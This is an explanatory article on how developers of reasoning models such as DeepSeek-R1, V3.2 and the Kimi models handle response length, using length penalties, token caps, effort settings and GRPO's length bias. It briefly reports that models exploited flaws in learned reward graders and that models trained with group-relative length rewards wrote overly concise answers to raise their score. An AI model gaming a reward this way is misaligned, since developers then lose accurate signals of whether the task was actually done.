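# Efficiency objectives disclosed in the training of frontier reasoning models, 2024–2026

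## How reasoning models are trained and why their answers cost tokens

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. The extra writing improves results in mathematics, programming and science, but every token, or piece of text, that the model generates costs money, both in training and in use. From late 2024, developers began to report ways to reduce this cost. Some lowered the training score of long answers, some set limits on length, and many let users choose how much work the model puts into a request. An efficiency objective is any part of training that favours fewer tokens for the same result.

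### Tokens and chains of thought

Language models process and generate text in tokens, which can be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. OpenAI estimates that a token averages about four characters in English. A model generates its output one token at a time, so an output twice as long takes roughly twice the computation.

Researchers had known for some years that language models solve more problems when a prompt asks them to work step by step. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model the company had trained to do this by default. The written reasoning is called the chain of thought, and the tokens in it are called reasoning tokens. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt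 at each. o1's accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent on a problem. OpenAI's charts plot compute on a logarithmic axis, so each further gain took a multiple of the compute used for the last one.

OpenAI decided not to show the raw chain of thought, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to keep an unedited record that it could monitor. Users of o1 saw a summary, but they still pay for the hidden text because OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output. OpenAI says a request can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* price listing puts that 2026 model at $50 per million output tokens, so 20,000 reasoning tokens cost the customer one dollar, even if the visible answer is a single number.

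The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, warns against taking the word "reasoning" literally and uses it only to mean writing an intermediate trace. By his account, most current language models do this, so the label no longer distinguishes a special class of product.

### One step of reinforcement learning

The habit comes largely from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the developer's software strengthens whatever worked. In mathematics and programming, another program can score each attempt by comparing the final answer with a known one or running the code against tests. This score is called a verifiable reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gave the fullest early account of the method. It covers the released model, R1, and an experimental forerunner, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained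 by reinforcement learning alone.

One complete attempt at a training problem is a rollout. At each step of R1-Zero's training the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 rollouts for each, 512 in all. A mathematics rollout earned 1 for accuracy if its final answer matched the reference and 0 if it did not, with a separate reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compared each rollout with the others on the same question:

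advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Take four rollouts of one problem, of which only the first is right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43.

| Rollout | Length in tokens | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | 2,000 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | 3,000 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | 1,000 | 0 | −0.58 |

The update makes the tokens of rollout A more likely and those of B, C and D less likely. Every token in A gets the same credit, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to a false start. A rare success counts for more than a common one. If three of the four had been right, each correct rollout would have received only +0.58, and the one failure −1.73. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency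 in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, call such a group degenerate and point out that its rollouts still had to be generated in full.

After the update, the new version of the model generates the next batch of rollouts. Old rollouts quickly become outdated, so the developer must keep paying to generate new ones.

### Why a reward for correctness leaves length free

The advantage formula does not use the table's second column. A correct rollout earns the same reward of 1 whether it has 600 tokens or 6,000, because R1-Zero's reward had terms for accuracy and format but none for length. A longer attempt could be more likely to succeed, since more tokens leave room to check a sum, catch a slip or start again by another method. If that fixes even a small share of answers, long rollouts are correct more often than short ones, and the update reinforces them. R1-Zero's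 responses did lengthen steadily during training.

The algebra is short, and *Cliff* works it out. *Cliff* (2026), which proposes a change to GRPO, defines the net push on length within a group as the sum of each rollout's advantage times its length. With rewards of 1 and 0 this reduces to

push = N × σ × (average length of correct rollouts − average length of wrong ones)

where N is the number of rollouts and σ the standard deviation of their rewards. For the four rollouts above that gives 4 × 0.43 × (6,000 − 2,000), or about +6,900, a push towards longer answers. Had rollout A needed only 1,000 tokens, the result would have been about −1,700 and the same reward would have shortened the model's answers. So a correctness reward has no taste for length as such. It amplifies whatever link between length and success the model's own attempts already show.

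That result assumes an idealised update, and real training differs from it in several ways. Developers set a maximum length, and a rollout that hits it almost always scores zero, which discourages longer responses. PPO, an older method, applies a small penalty at every token for drifting away from a reference model, and DeepSeek suggests that this may implicitly penalise long responses; GRPO handles the drift separately. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found a bias in GRPO's objective, which divides each rollout's contribution by its length. Per token, this reinforces short correct answers more strongly than long ones and discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Some of the reported growth in length may therefore come from the formula rather than from any benefit of longer reasoning.

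Training also reinforces padding, because all the tokens of a successful rollout share its credit, whether or not they were useful. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that models trained with unconstrained reinforcement learning often drift towards overlong reasoning in which many tokens contribute little, a pattern developers call overthinking.

### Three costs of length

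The most familiar of these is serving cost, which is what a provider spends to answer users' requests after training. Outsiders rarely see it and have to go by prices, which include a margin. Prices still show where the expense lies, since OpenAI charges five times as much for an output token from GPT-6 Astra as for an input token.

Rollout cost is what the developer spends generating attempts during reinforcement learning. In *Seer*, Qin, He and colleagues (2025) measured three production workloads at the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and found that generation took 63% to 87% of each training cycle, with the highest share for Moonshot's own large model, Kimi-K2. Gholipour and colleagues collected earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90%. In their own smaller test, the share was 49%, rising to 58% with longer chains of thought, so it depends on how much the model writes. *Taming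 the Long-Tail* (2025) describes a ByteDance training run in which a model with 32 billion parameters took 11 days on 128 processors to complete 385 steps, or about 41 minutes a step. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1 used about 2 trillion generated tokens and cost about $1 million, roughly a fifth of the cost of pre-training the underlying model. The estimate has many uncertainties.

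Rollouts and user requests often run on the same software, but output length affects training and serving differently. A provider's serving cost depends on the total number of tokens served. In synchronous training, each update waits for the whole batch, so the slowest rollouts determine how long a step takes. Qin and colleagues saw outputs ranging from a few hundred tokens to 96,000, and the final stretch, when a handful of very long rollouts were still running and most processors were idle, could take almost half the generation time. Cutting off the longest rollouts can therefore save a great deal of training time while barely changing the average answer length, whereas shortening every answer slightly does more to reduce serving cost. Some developers reduce the delay by letting generation and updating overlap, which means training on slightly outdated rollouts.

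Besides adding to the bill, reasoning tokens make the user wait longer. Microsoft calculates response time for its Azure OpenAI service as the time to the first token, plus the average time between tokens multiplied by the number of tokens. At an assumed 20 milliseconds per token, 10,000 reasoning tokens delay the answer by more than three minutes. As a rule of thumb, OpenAI's *Latency optimization* guide says that halving the output may halve the wait, while halving the prompt may reduce it by only 1% to 5%. Anthropic recommends a small model at low effort for time-sensitive applications.

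A shorter chain of thought reduces all three costs at once. This makes it hard to infer a developer's motive from the training design alone, since a developer who cares only about training time could choose the same length penalty as one who cares only about how long users wait.

### Where a developer can act on length

*DLER* (2025) gives the general form of a length penalty as the correctness reward plus a length term that lowers the score of longer responses. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, and four rollouts of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens are all correct. Without the penalty, they form a degenerate group and the model learns nothing from them. With it, they score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and their advantages run from +1.07 for the shortest to −1.60 for the longest, so the model learns only to be brief. But a correct rollout of 12,000 tokens would score −0.2, below a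 wrong one of 1,000 tokens at −0.1, and the model would learn to give up early on hard problems. Much of the variety in published designs comes from attempts to avoid that outcome.

The **maximum rollout length** is the number of tokens at which the training software stops generation. It was 32,768 for most of R1-Zero's training. An attempt that is cut off before it reaches an answer receives no accuracy reward, so the cap works like a length penalty with a single threshold. The simplest length penalty in *DLER*, which gives zero reward to any response over a limit, is almost the same. But every developer needs some cap, if only because memory is finite, so having one is weak evidence that a developer wanted shorter reasoning.

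**The fine-tuning examples.** In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate responses the developer supplies, including their length. Before R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek had another of its models write brief worked answers to sums such as 5 + 4, each with a sentence or two of reasoning. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's responses is called distillation, and DeepSeek used it to train several smaller models on R1's reasoning. In a variant called on-policy distillation, the student model writes its own attempts and the teacher model scores them token by token. With either method, a student can learn to be concise from a concise teacher, even if the student's own training includes no length term.

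OpenAI's customers can set an effort level, which ranges on some models from none to max, and can separately limit the total number of output tokens. The token limit simply cuts off generation, so it would work on any model. If a request reaches the limit, the response comes back incomplete, possibly before any visible text, and the customer still pays for the reasoning. OpenAI suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first. An effort level usually reaches the model as an instruction in the prompt, and Raschka explains that an arbitrary model would not respond to it properly without suitable training. Models that do respond properly have nearly always been trained to do so, through the reward or the examples.

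### What counts as disclosure

Developers disclose this information in three kinds of document. Technical reports describe how a company built a model, sometimes including the reward formula. The most detailed reports tend to come from companies that also release the model's weights (its learned parameters) for download. System cards accompany a release and mainly cover safety tests. Developer documentation covers the settings available to customers, how to use them and what they cost.

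According to OpenAI's guide, lower effort favours speed and lower token usage. Either a length penalty that varied with the effort label or fine-tuning on examples of different lengths would produce that behaviour, so the documentation does not establish the training objective. Raschka suspects that OpenAI combined the two. He may well be right, but he presents this as an educated guess because the company has not published its method. Epoch AI observed in 2025 that most frontier developers had revealed relatively little about how they train reasoning models, with DeepSeek the main exception.

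If a report doesn't mention a length penalty, training may still have used one, unless the report describes the whole reward, as DeepSeek's does for R1-Zero.

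## Growth in reasoning length without a charge: DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 both appeared in January 2025, but only Moonshot penalized its model for length. DeepSeek's training is therefore a baseline for what happens to a model's reasoning when a right answer earns the same reward at any length. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy and format count equally towards R1-Zero's reward. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models (neural networks trained to grade answers) for reasoning tasks, because it had seen models exploit the graders' flaws in long training runs. Using a program to compare answers with a reference also avoids the unintended preference for long or short answers that a learned grader can develop.

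To interfere as little as possible, DeepSeek skipped fine-tuning on worked examples and prompted the model only to reason and then answer. It hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried. GRPO discourages the model from drifting away from an older copy of itself, but DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps. The model's style and the length of its responses could therefore change a great deal during training.

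### Longer answers and higher scores

Across 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. On MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, most of the gain came on the harder problems. Accuracy on the three easiest levels soon reached 90% to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%. The average response to the training problems grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

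DeepSeek had to pay for the computing time to generate those tokens, even though training did not penalize the model for using them. The run produced about 5.3 million rollouts, at 512 per step. DeepSeek estimates that it cost $202,000, or roughly four cents a rollout, assuming that each processor rents for $2 an hour. The fine-tuning data and the training of R1 itself brought the total to $294,000, well below Epoch AI's outside estimate of about $1 million for R1's reinforcement learning. This low cost may help explain why DeepSeek could afford not to penalize length.

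DeepSeek interprets the growth in reasoning length as the model learning on its own that longer reasoning helps, and describes it as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation". The company says the extra length fostered more sophisticated behaviour, such as checking earlier steps and trying alternative methods, which in turn raised the scores. As evidence, it counted ten words associated with reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. It also prints a passage in which an intermediate version of the model interrupts its algebra with "Wait, wait" and announces an "aha moment".

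Scores and reasoning length both rose with the number of training steps, but this does not establish that one caused the other. A model could become more accurate and more long-winded for partly separate reasons.

### The cap on length, and its doubling

DeepSeek did not penalize reasoning length when training R1-Zero, but it did cap it. The cap was 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 for the remaining 2,200. Response length and performance both jumped when the cap was raised, and DeepSeek attributes the jump to the higher cap.

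The sudden jump when DeepSeek raised the length limit is the paper's best evidence that longer reasoning was useful, because it can be tied to a specific change. The old limit must have been cutting off some attempts that would have reached a correct answer. DeepSeek does not report a second run with the old limit left in place, but ordinary training progress would be unlikely to produce such a sudden jump. The evidence mainly concerns the longest attempts, and does little to show whether a response of a few thousand tokens to an easier problem had to be that long.

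Part of the growth followed DeepSeek's decision to double the limit, which is also hard to reconcile with the claim that only the model's own adaptation drove it. The higher limit could also explain one of DeepSeek's observations. The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek infers that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages, but the spikes came at about the time DeepSeek raised the limit, and longer responses have more room for the word.

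### Whether the reflection helped

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, a paper from Sea AI Lab and two universities in Singapore, compares R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model it was trained from, on 500 MATH problems. Correct answers averaged 621 characters from the base model and 4,965 from R1-Zero, while wrong answers averaged 1,039 and 8,206, so both became about eight times as long. DeepSeek's paper leaves unclear whether its count of reflective words was per response. If it was, those words grew no faster than the text around them. DeepSeek's list also includes "but" and "however", which appear in any long argument. The Singapore paper leaves even "wait" out of its own keyword list, because the word often appeared without real reflection.

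Using a stricter list and a second language model as a cross-check, the team found that DeepSeek-V3-Base produced a fair amount of self-reflection before any reinforcement learning. One of its answers to a problem about Pascal's triangle included the remark "Wait, I'm overthinking." Training made such passages more common.

The same team then tested whether responses with reflection were more accurate. For each question on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight tries, they sampled 100 responses and compared the accuracy of those with and without reflection. In nearly half of the comparisons, the reflective responses were no more accurate. Comparing responses to the same question is fairer than comparing long and short answers across a whole exam, where hard questions produce both more text and more mistakes. However, the test covers only the finished model. The team leaves open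 the possibility that reflection helped during training by leading the model to solutions that it later reached more directly.

### The length bias in GRPO

Some of the growth may have had nothing to do with better reasoning, because of the bias that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found in GRPO. The division by length gives each token the weight

token weight = advantage of the rollout ÷ number of tokens in the rollout

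If half the attempts in a group are right, every wrong attempt has an advantage of −1, whatever its length. The table compares two wrong attempts under this rule and under one without the division.

| Wrong answer | Per token, with division | Whole answer, with division | Per token, without division | Whole answer, without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −1 | −1 | −1,000 |
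| 10,000 tokens | −0.0001 | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

With the division, the update discourages each token of the long failure only a tenth as strongly as each token of the short one. Over many updates, the model learns to avoid short failures faster than long ones. The division also makes the token cap less effective at limiting length. Each token of a rollout that reached 32,768 tokens without an answer would have been discouraged only about 1/33 as strongly as each token of a 1,000-token failure.

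The proposed correction, which the team calls Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), divides every rollout by the same constant instead of by its own length. It also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions that almost all attempts get right or almost all get wrong. To test the correction, the team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, on MATH problems with each algorithm and a reward for correctness alone. Responses lengthened under both as the reward rose. When the improvement slowed, responses kept getting longer under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO wrote much shorter wrong answers without losing accuracy.

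In that experiment, some of the growth in length accompanied real improvement and remained after the correction, while the bias inflated the growth that continued after the improvement had slowed. Other groups' reproductions of R1-Zero's lengthening cannot show how general this is. Several used PPO, whose formula does not divide by length, but the team checked five popular open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five do. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pre-training, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

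It is unknown how much of R1-Zero's growth in length the bias explains, and the team gives no figure. The MATH measurements suggest that its effect was limited. The bias lengthens wrong answers and shortens right ones, so if it had been the main cause, wrong answers should have grown proportionally more. Instead, they were about 1.7 times as long as right ones both before and after training. The comparison is imperfect because R1-Zero had learned to solve many of the questions that the base model failed, so the questions it still failed were harder. The same model also writes both kinds of answer, so habits it picks up from long wrong answers may lengthen its right ones. Even so, correct answers grew eightfold, which is hard to attribute mostly to a formula that rewards them for being short.

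R1-Zero may not even have had this bias. The current version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives an objective that treats each response as a single unit and does not divide by length. DeepSeek's later report on V3.2 describes the same algorithm with that division. Printed formulas sometimes simplify the code, so neither formula proves what DeepSeek ran in 2024 and 2025. The bias could plausibly account for some of the length of R1-Zero's failed attempts, and perhaps some of the later growth, but the evidence does not support attributing more to it.

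### Overthinking in the released model

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. DeepSeek built R1 mainly to fix this, using several stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The new reward included a term for the share of words in the intended language and, for general requests, scores from learned reward models. It still had no term for length. To keep length from affecting the helpfulness score, DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on pairs of responses of comparable length and used it to score only the final summary, not the reasoning.

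R1 also learned long reasoning by imitation. DeepSeek fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples that averaged 5,355 tokens, with category averages ranging from about 1,400 for general requests to over 7,400 for programming. Most of the reasoning examples came from an earlier stage of R1's reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. It filtered out those with mixed languages or long paragraphs but reports no filter on total length. The examples for simple messages such as "hello" had no chain of thought.

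The paper lists token efficiency among R1's limitations. R1 uses fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones, which DeepSeek presents as an advantage over methods such as majority voting. But DeepSeek acknowledges that R1 still reasons excessively on some simpler questions, which it calls "overthinking." It does not suggest that R1 thinks too long about hard questions, and the next version of the model spent far more tokens on those.

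### R1-0528 doubles the length

DeepSeek updated R1 on 28 May 2025, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. In the model card for the new version, R1-0528, which the hosting company FriendliAI reproduces, DeepSeek reports that accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 70% to 87.5% and that the average number of tokens per question rose from 12,000 to 23,000. DeepSeek credits the improvement to "enhanced thinking depth" and evidently considered the greater length worth advertising. NVIDIA, which also offers the model, lists the 23,000 tokens per question among the properties of the model's output.

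The error rate fell by more than half, while average token use nearly doubled. These figures compare two finished models, and the card does not separate the effect of length from that of other changes in training. It also does not describe the reward used to train R1-0528, which may or may not have included a length term. If it did, the term was too weak to prevent the increase in tokens.

### A length penalty in V3.2

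By December 2025 DeepSeek had added a length penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report by Liu, Mei, Lin and colleagues at the company, lists the rewards for reasoning and agent tasks as "rule-based outcome reward, length penalty, and language consistency reward". In agent tasks, the model acts through tools such as a search engine or a code editor. According to the report, DeepSeek imposed stricter token constraints on the official model to reduce deployment costs and latency. The report does not mention the cost of rollouts.

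The report also omits most of what another developer would need to copy the design. It gives no formula or size for the length penalty, and does not say whether the penalty applies to wrong answers as well as right ones. Its published version of GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, as the Singapore team had recommended, but keeps the division by length. If the training code matches, DeepSeek was penalising length with one term while the division by length weakened the per-token penalty on long wrong answers.

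DeepSeek released an experimental variant, V3.2-Speciale, alongside V3.2 to find out what longer thinking could achieve. *DeepSeek-V3.2* says in its training section that the variant was trained with a "reduced length penalty", but its discussion of results refers to "removal of the restriction". The training section is more specific, so it is more likely that DeepSeek reduced the penalty than that it removed it. The table shows the accuracy and average output tokens that *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports for both models and for Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro.

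| Benchmark | V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 93.1%, 16,000 | 96.0%, 23,000 | 95.0%, 15,000 |
| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 92.5%, 19,000 | 99.2%, 27,000 | 97.5%, 16,000 |
| IMOAnswerBench (mathematics) | 78.3%, 27,000 | 84.5%, 45,000 | 83.3%, 18,000 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3%, 16,000 | 88.7%, 27,000 | 90.7%, 13,000 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 82.4%, 7,000 | 85.7%, 16,000 | 91.9%, 8,000 |

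Speciale gained between 3 and 7 percentage points on these tests and used 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tokens. The gain cannot all be credited to the lighter penalty, because the two models' training differed in other ways. DeepSeek trained Speciale only on reasoning data, but trained V3.2 on agent tasks and general conversation as well. It also gave Speciale extra data and a separate reward method for mathematical proofs. The penalty is more likely to explain the difference in length, though the training data could have affected that too.

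The Gemini column shows that longer reasoning is not the only way to improve accuracy. Google's model scored higher than V3.2 on all five tests and used fewer tokens on four of them, and DeepSeek calls Speciale's token efficiency significantly inferior to Gemini's. Among DeepSeek's own models, V3.2 scored higher on the 2025 AIME than R1-0528 with about 30% fewer tokens, and Speciale scored higher still at the same average length as R1-0528. DeepSeek attributes V3.2's performance to a larger investment in reinforcement learning.

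The penalty was one of several ways DeepSeek reduced computation in V3.2. A new attention mechanism reduced the computation for each token of a long text by having the model attend to 2,048 selected earlier tokens instead of all of them. DeepSeek also stopped discarding the model's reasoning between steps of an agent task. Under R1's rules, the software discarded earlier reasoning when a new message arrived, so the model had to work through the problem again after every tool call. V3.2 keeps its reasoning until the user sends a new message.

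Even with these measures, V3.2 often verified its work redundantly on some agent tasks. The record of its steps then exceeded its 128,000-token context window, which lowered its scores. DeepSeek had not trained it in those environments, so what it learned from a penalty on other tasks may not have carried over.

DeepSeek still treated longer reasoning as a good sign on the hardest problems. For the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allows 50 submissions per problem, it had Speciale generate 500 candidate solutions to each problem. It removed any that were invalid or in which the model had given up, then submitted the 50 with the longest reasoning. These submissions earned a gold-medal score, but DeepSeek reports no comparison with 50 chosen at random.

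In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) recommended V3.2 for daily use and warned that Speciale "requires higher token usage". It charged the same price per token for both, so users paid for Speciale's longer reasoning through the extra tokens. DeepSeek offered Speciale only to developers, without tool use, and scheduled the service to end on 15 December, two weeks after launch.

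## Length penalties and token budgets in the Kimi models

Moonshot published the formula for its length penalty in January 2025, more than ten months before DeepSeek disclosed that it used one, and has since changed the design twice. Kimi k1.5's training compared the length of each response with the lengths of other responses to the same problem. Kimi K2's training set a fixed token limit for each type of task, and Kimi K2.5's set a limit for each problem that applied only part of the time. Moonshot withholds most of the numerical settings, but the formulas are enough to work out what each rule rewards.

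### The length reward in Kimi k1.5

Moonshot saw responses lengthen during reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero, and agreed that the extra length improved performance. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) nevertheless called this growth overthinking and gave three reasons to limit it: very long reasoning uses a lot of compute in training, it does so again when the model answers users, and people often do not prefer it. The report gives no data for the last reason. Its use of "overthinking" is broader than usual, since it includes growth that was still raising scores.

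The penalty works within the group of responses that the model writes to one problem. The software finds the shortest and the longest and calculates for each response

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest)

so λ runs from 0.5 for the shortest response to −0.5 for the longest. A correct response receives λ as its length reward. A wrong one receives λ or 0, whichever is smaller. If all the responses have the same length, they all receive 0. The software then multiplies the length reward by a weight, which Moonshot does not disclose, and adds it to the usual 1 or 0 for correctness.

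If the model writes four responses of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens, the range is 8,000 tokens and the values of λ are 0.5, 0.25, 0 and −0.5. The length rewards depend on which responses are correct.

| Correct responses | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 6,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Only the shortest | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Only the longest | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
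| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

A response in the longer half of the length range receives the same penalty whether it is right or wrong, but only a correct response earns a bonus for falling in the shorter half. If 2,000 and 6,000 tokens both fall in the shorter half, wrong answers of those lengths score the same, so the model gains nothing by giving up sooner.

The rule also caps the length penalty on a correct answer, unlike a penalty that grows with every token. A correct response scores at least 1 minus half the weight and a wrong one scores at most 0, so correct answers score higher than wrong ones as long as the weight is below 2.

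Even so, the update can discourage a correct answer, because it compares each reward with the group's mean. If the weight is 1 and only the 6,000-token response is wrong, the total rewards for the same four lengths, from shortest to longest, are 1.5, 1.25, 0 and 0.5. The mean is 0.81, so the correct 10,000-token response falls 0.31 below it and becomes less likely. This happens at any weight above about 0.44. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* describes the same difficulty for a different length penalty. When 15 of 16 responses are correct, advantages must still sum to zero, so correct responses of above-average length may get negative ones. The difficulty is smaller on hard problems, where few responses are correct. If only the 10,000-token response is correct, the length reward halves its score to 0.5, but that is still the only score above the mean.

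### A charge on relative length

Moonshot's rule sets λ by where a response's length falls between the shortest and longest responses, with no fixed number of tokens. Responses of 200, 400, 600 and 1,000 tokens therefore have the same λ values as the four above, and so do responses of 30,000, 30,200, 30,400 and 30,800. In that last group, the longest response is less than 3% longer than the shortest, but its λ is a full point lower. A single very long response also changes λ for others. If the longest of the original four had 34,000 tokens instead of 10,000, λ for the 6,000-token response would rise from 0 to 0.375.

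This spares Moonshot from deciding how many tokens each problem deserves. A problem whose solutions all need 20,000 tokens incurs no extra penalty for being hard. The drawback is that the shortest correct response earns the bonus however short the whole group has become, so the pressure to shorten responses never stops. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, warn that models exploit such comparisons by writing overly concise answers, especially to simple questions. When they trained a model with a different reward that also compares responses within a group, training accuracy at first fell while the total reward rose. Moonshot's rule has the same weakness in principle, but their experiment does not show that it affected k1.5.

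The strength of a length penalty also depends on the update rule. When all four responses are correct, their rewards differ only by length, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the penalty's weight. The advantages are +1.18, +0.51, −0.17 and −1.52 whether the weight is 1 or 0.001. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) derives this effect for a similar penalty and reports that, with the division in place, responses shortened rapidly and accuracy dropped sharply. Moonshot's update for k1.5 subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. With a weight of 0.1, the four advantages are +0.04, +0.02, −0.01 and −0.06, much smaller than the gap of 1 between a right and a wrong answer. The update also does not divide by response length, so it has neither of the GRPO features that the Singapore team's Dr. GRPO removes.

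Moonshot's choice to penalize wrong answers for length looks riskier. When every answer in a group is wrong, the length reward is the only training signal. Such groups may have been common in k1.5's training, because Moonshot sampled problems more often when the model tended to fail them.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, studied this danger by training Alibaba's small Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO and eleven different rewards. Rewards with a continuous length term on wrong answers consistently led to collapse, in which responses become too short for reasoning and accuracy falls. Even in a run where that term was thirty times weaker than the term on correct answers, accuracy on MATH-500 had fallen from 88.8% to 65.8% after 1,200 steps, and the average response from 5,553 tokens to 901. Training stayed largely stable with rewards that used a simple threshold.

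These results are weak evidence about k1.5. Lee and colleagues blame the collapse partly on GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which k1.5 does not use. Moonshot's formula does divide by the range of lengths, so two wrong answers of 5,000 and 5,010 tokens receive 0 and −0.5, but the weight keeps that difference bounded. The experiment also gives mixed support for its conclusion, since one of the two runs that applied the length term only to correct answers collapsed too. The formula printed for the weaker terms subtracts more from short wrong answers than from long ones, the reverse of what the explanation assumes.

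In preliminary experiments, Moonshot found that the length penalty could slow learning early in training, so it trained k1.5 without the penalty at first and then applied it at a constant weight for the rest of the run. Moonshot calls this a gradual warm-up, but it describes a single switch and does not disclose when the switch happened. It also publishes no comparison of k1.5 with and without the penalty, so it is unknown how many tokens the penalty saved or how it affected accuracy. Its ablations, which change one component at a time, cover model size, the use of wrong answers in the update and the order of the training problems.

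The penalty was meant to restrain growth in length while Moonshot continued to pursue longer reasoning. Moonshot extended the context window to 128,000 tokens for k1.5's final run and saw continued improvement on hard benchmarks. To keep the computation for such long responses manageable during training, it used partial rollouts. When a response reaches the token limit for the current iteration, the software stores the unfinished text and continues it in the next one, so that one long response doesn't hold up the rest. The software can also detect when a response begins to repeat itself, stop it early and give it an extra penalty.

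### Long2short

Moonshot built two versions of k1.5, one that reasons at length and one that answers in far fewer tokens. It tried four methods of transferring what the long version had learned to the short one, a task it called long2short.

Model merging averages the weights of a long-reasoning model and a shorter one and needs no training. In shortest rejection sampling, the model answers each question eight times and Moonshot fine-tunes it on the shortest correct answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Moonshot used the shortest correct response as the preferred one and longer responses as the rejected ones, including correct responses 1.5 times as long. Long2short reinforcement learning is a second round of training that starts from a checkpoint with a good balance of performance and length. It applies the length reward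 and also cuts the maximum rollout length sharply, so some correct responses earn no reward because they are too long.

The reinforcement learning method was the most token-efficient. Its model scored 60.8% on the 2024 AIME, averaged over eight runs, using a mean of 3,272 tokens. Moonshot's shortest model scored 88.2% on MATH-500 and used about as many tokens as other companies' short models. The table compares Moonshot's scores for its two versions with its figures for two models that do not reason at length.

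| Benchmark | k1.5 long | k1.5 short | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.5% | 60.8% | 39.2% | 16.0% |
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 94.6% | 90.2% | 78.3% |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 74.9% | 70.1% | – | 65.3% |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 38.6% | 31.0% | – | 35.6% |

The short version trailed the long one by 1.6 percentage points on MATH-500 and by 16.7 on the AIME, so most of the loss came on the harder problems. The short version still beat DeepSeek-V3 by more than 20 points on the AIME. Much of what a model learns by reasoning at length thus seems to remain when its responses are shortened, although the two companies' models differ in many other ways. Moonshot does not give the average response length behind the long version's 77.5% on the AIME, so it is unknown how many more tokens the higher score required. The company left to future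 work the problem of reducing overthinking without hurting the model's ability to explore.

### Kimi K2's budgets by type of task

Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, was a "non-thinking" model, meaning it answered without an extended chain of thought. Moonshot still trained it with reinforcement learning, which it expected to lengthen the model's responses. In *Kimi K2*, the Kimi Team (2025) accepts that longer responses can help with complex reasoning but argues that in other domains the benefit often does not justify the inference cost.

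Moonshot set a token budget for each type of task, and cut off and penalized responses that exceeded it. It discloses neither the budgets nor the size of the penalty. It presents the budgets as an addition to k1.5's training algorithm but does not mention k1.5's length reward, so the budgets may have replaced that reward.

In the earlier example of four responses, a budget of 5,000 tokens would not penalise or favour either the 2,000-token or the 4,000-token response. The other two would stop at 5,000 tokens and receive the penalty, even if they were about to reach the right answer. Once every response fits the budget, it no longer pushes the model to be brief. The budget also saves computation during training, because the four rollouts would take 16,000 tokens instead of 22,000. k1.5's rule, by contrast, needs every response's full length before any of them can be scored.

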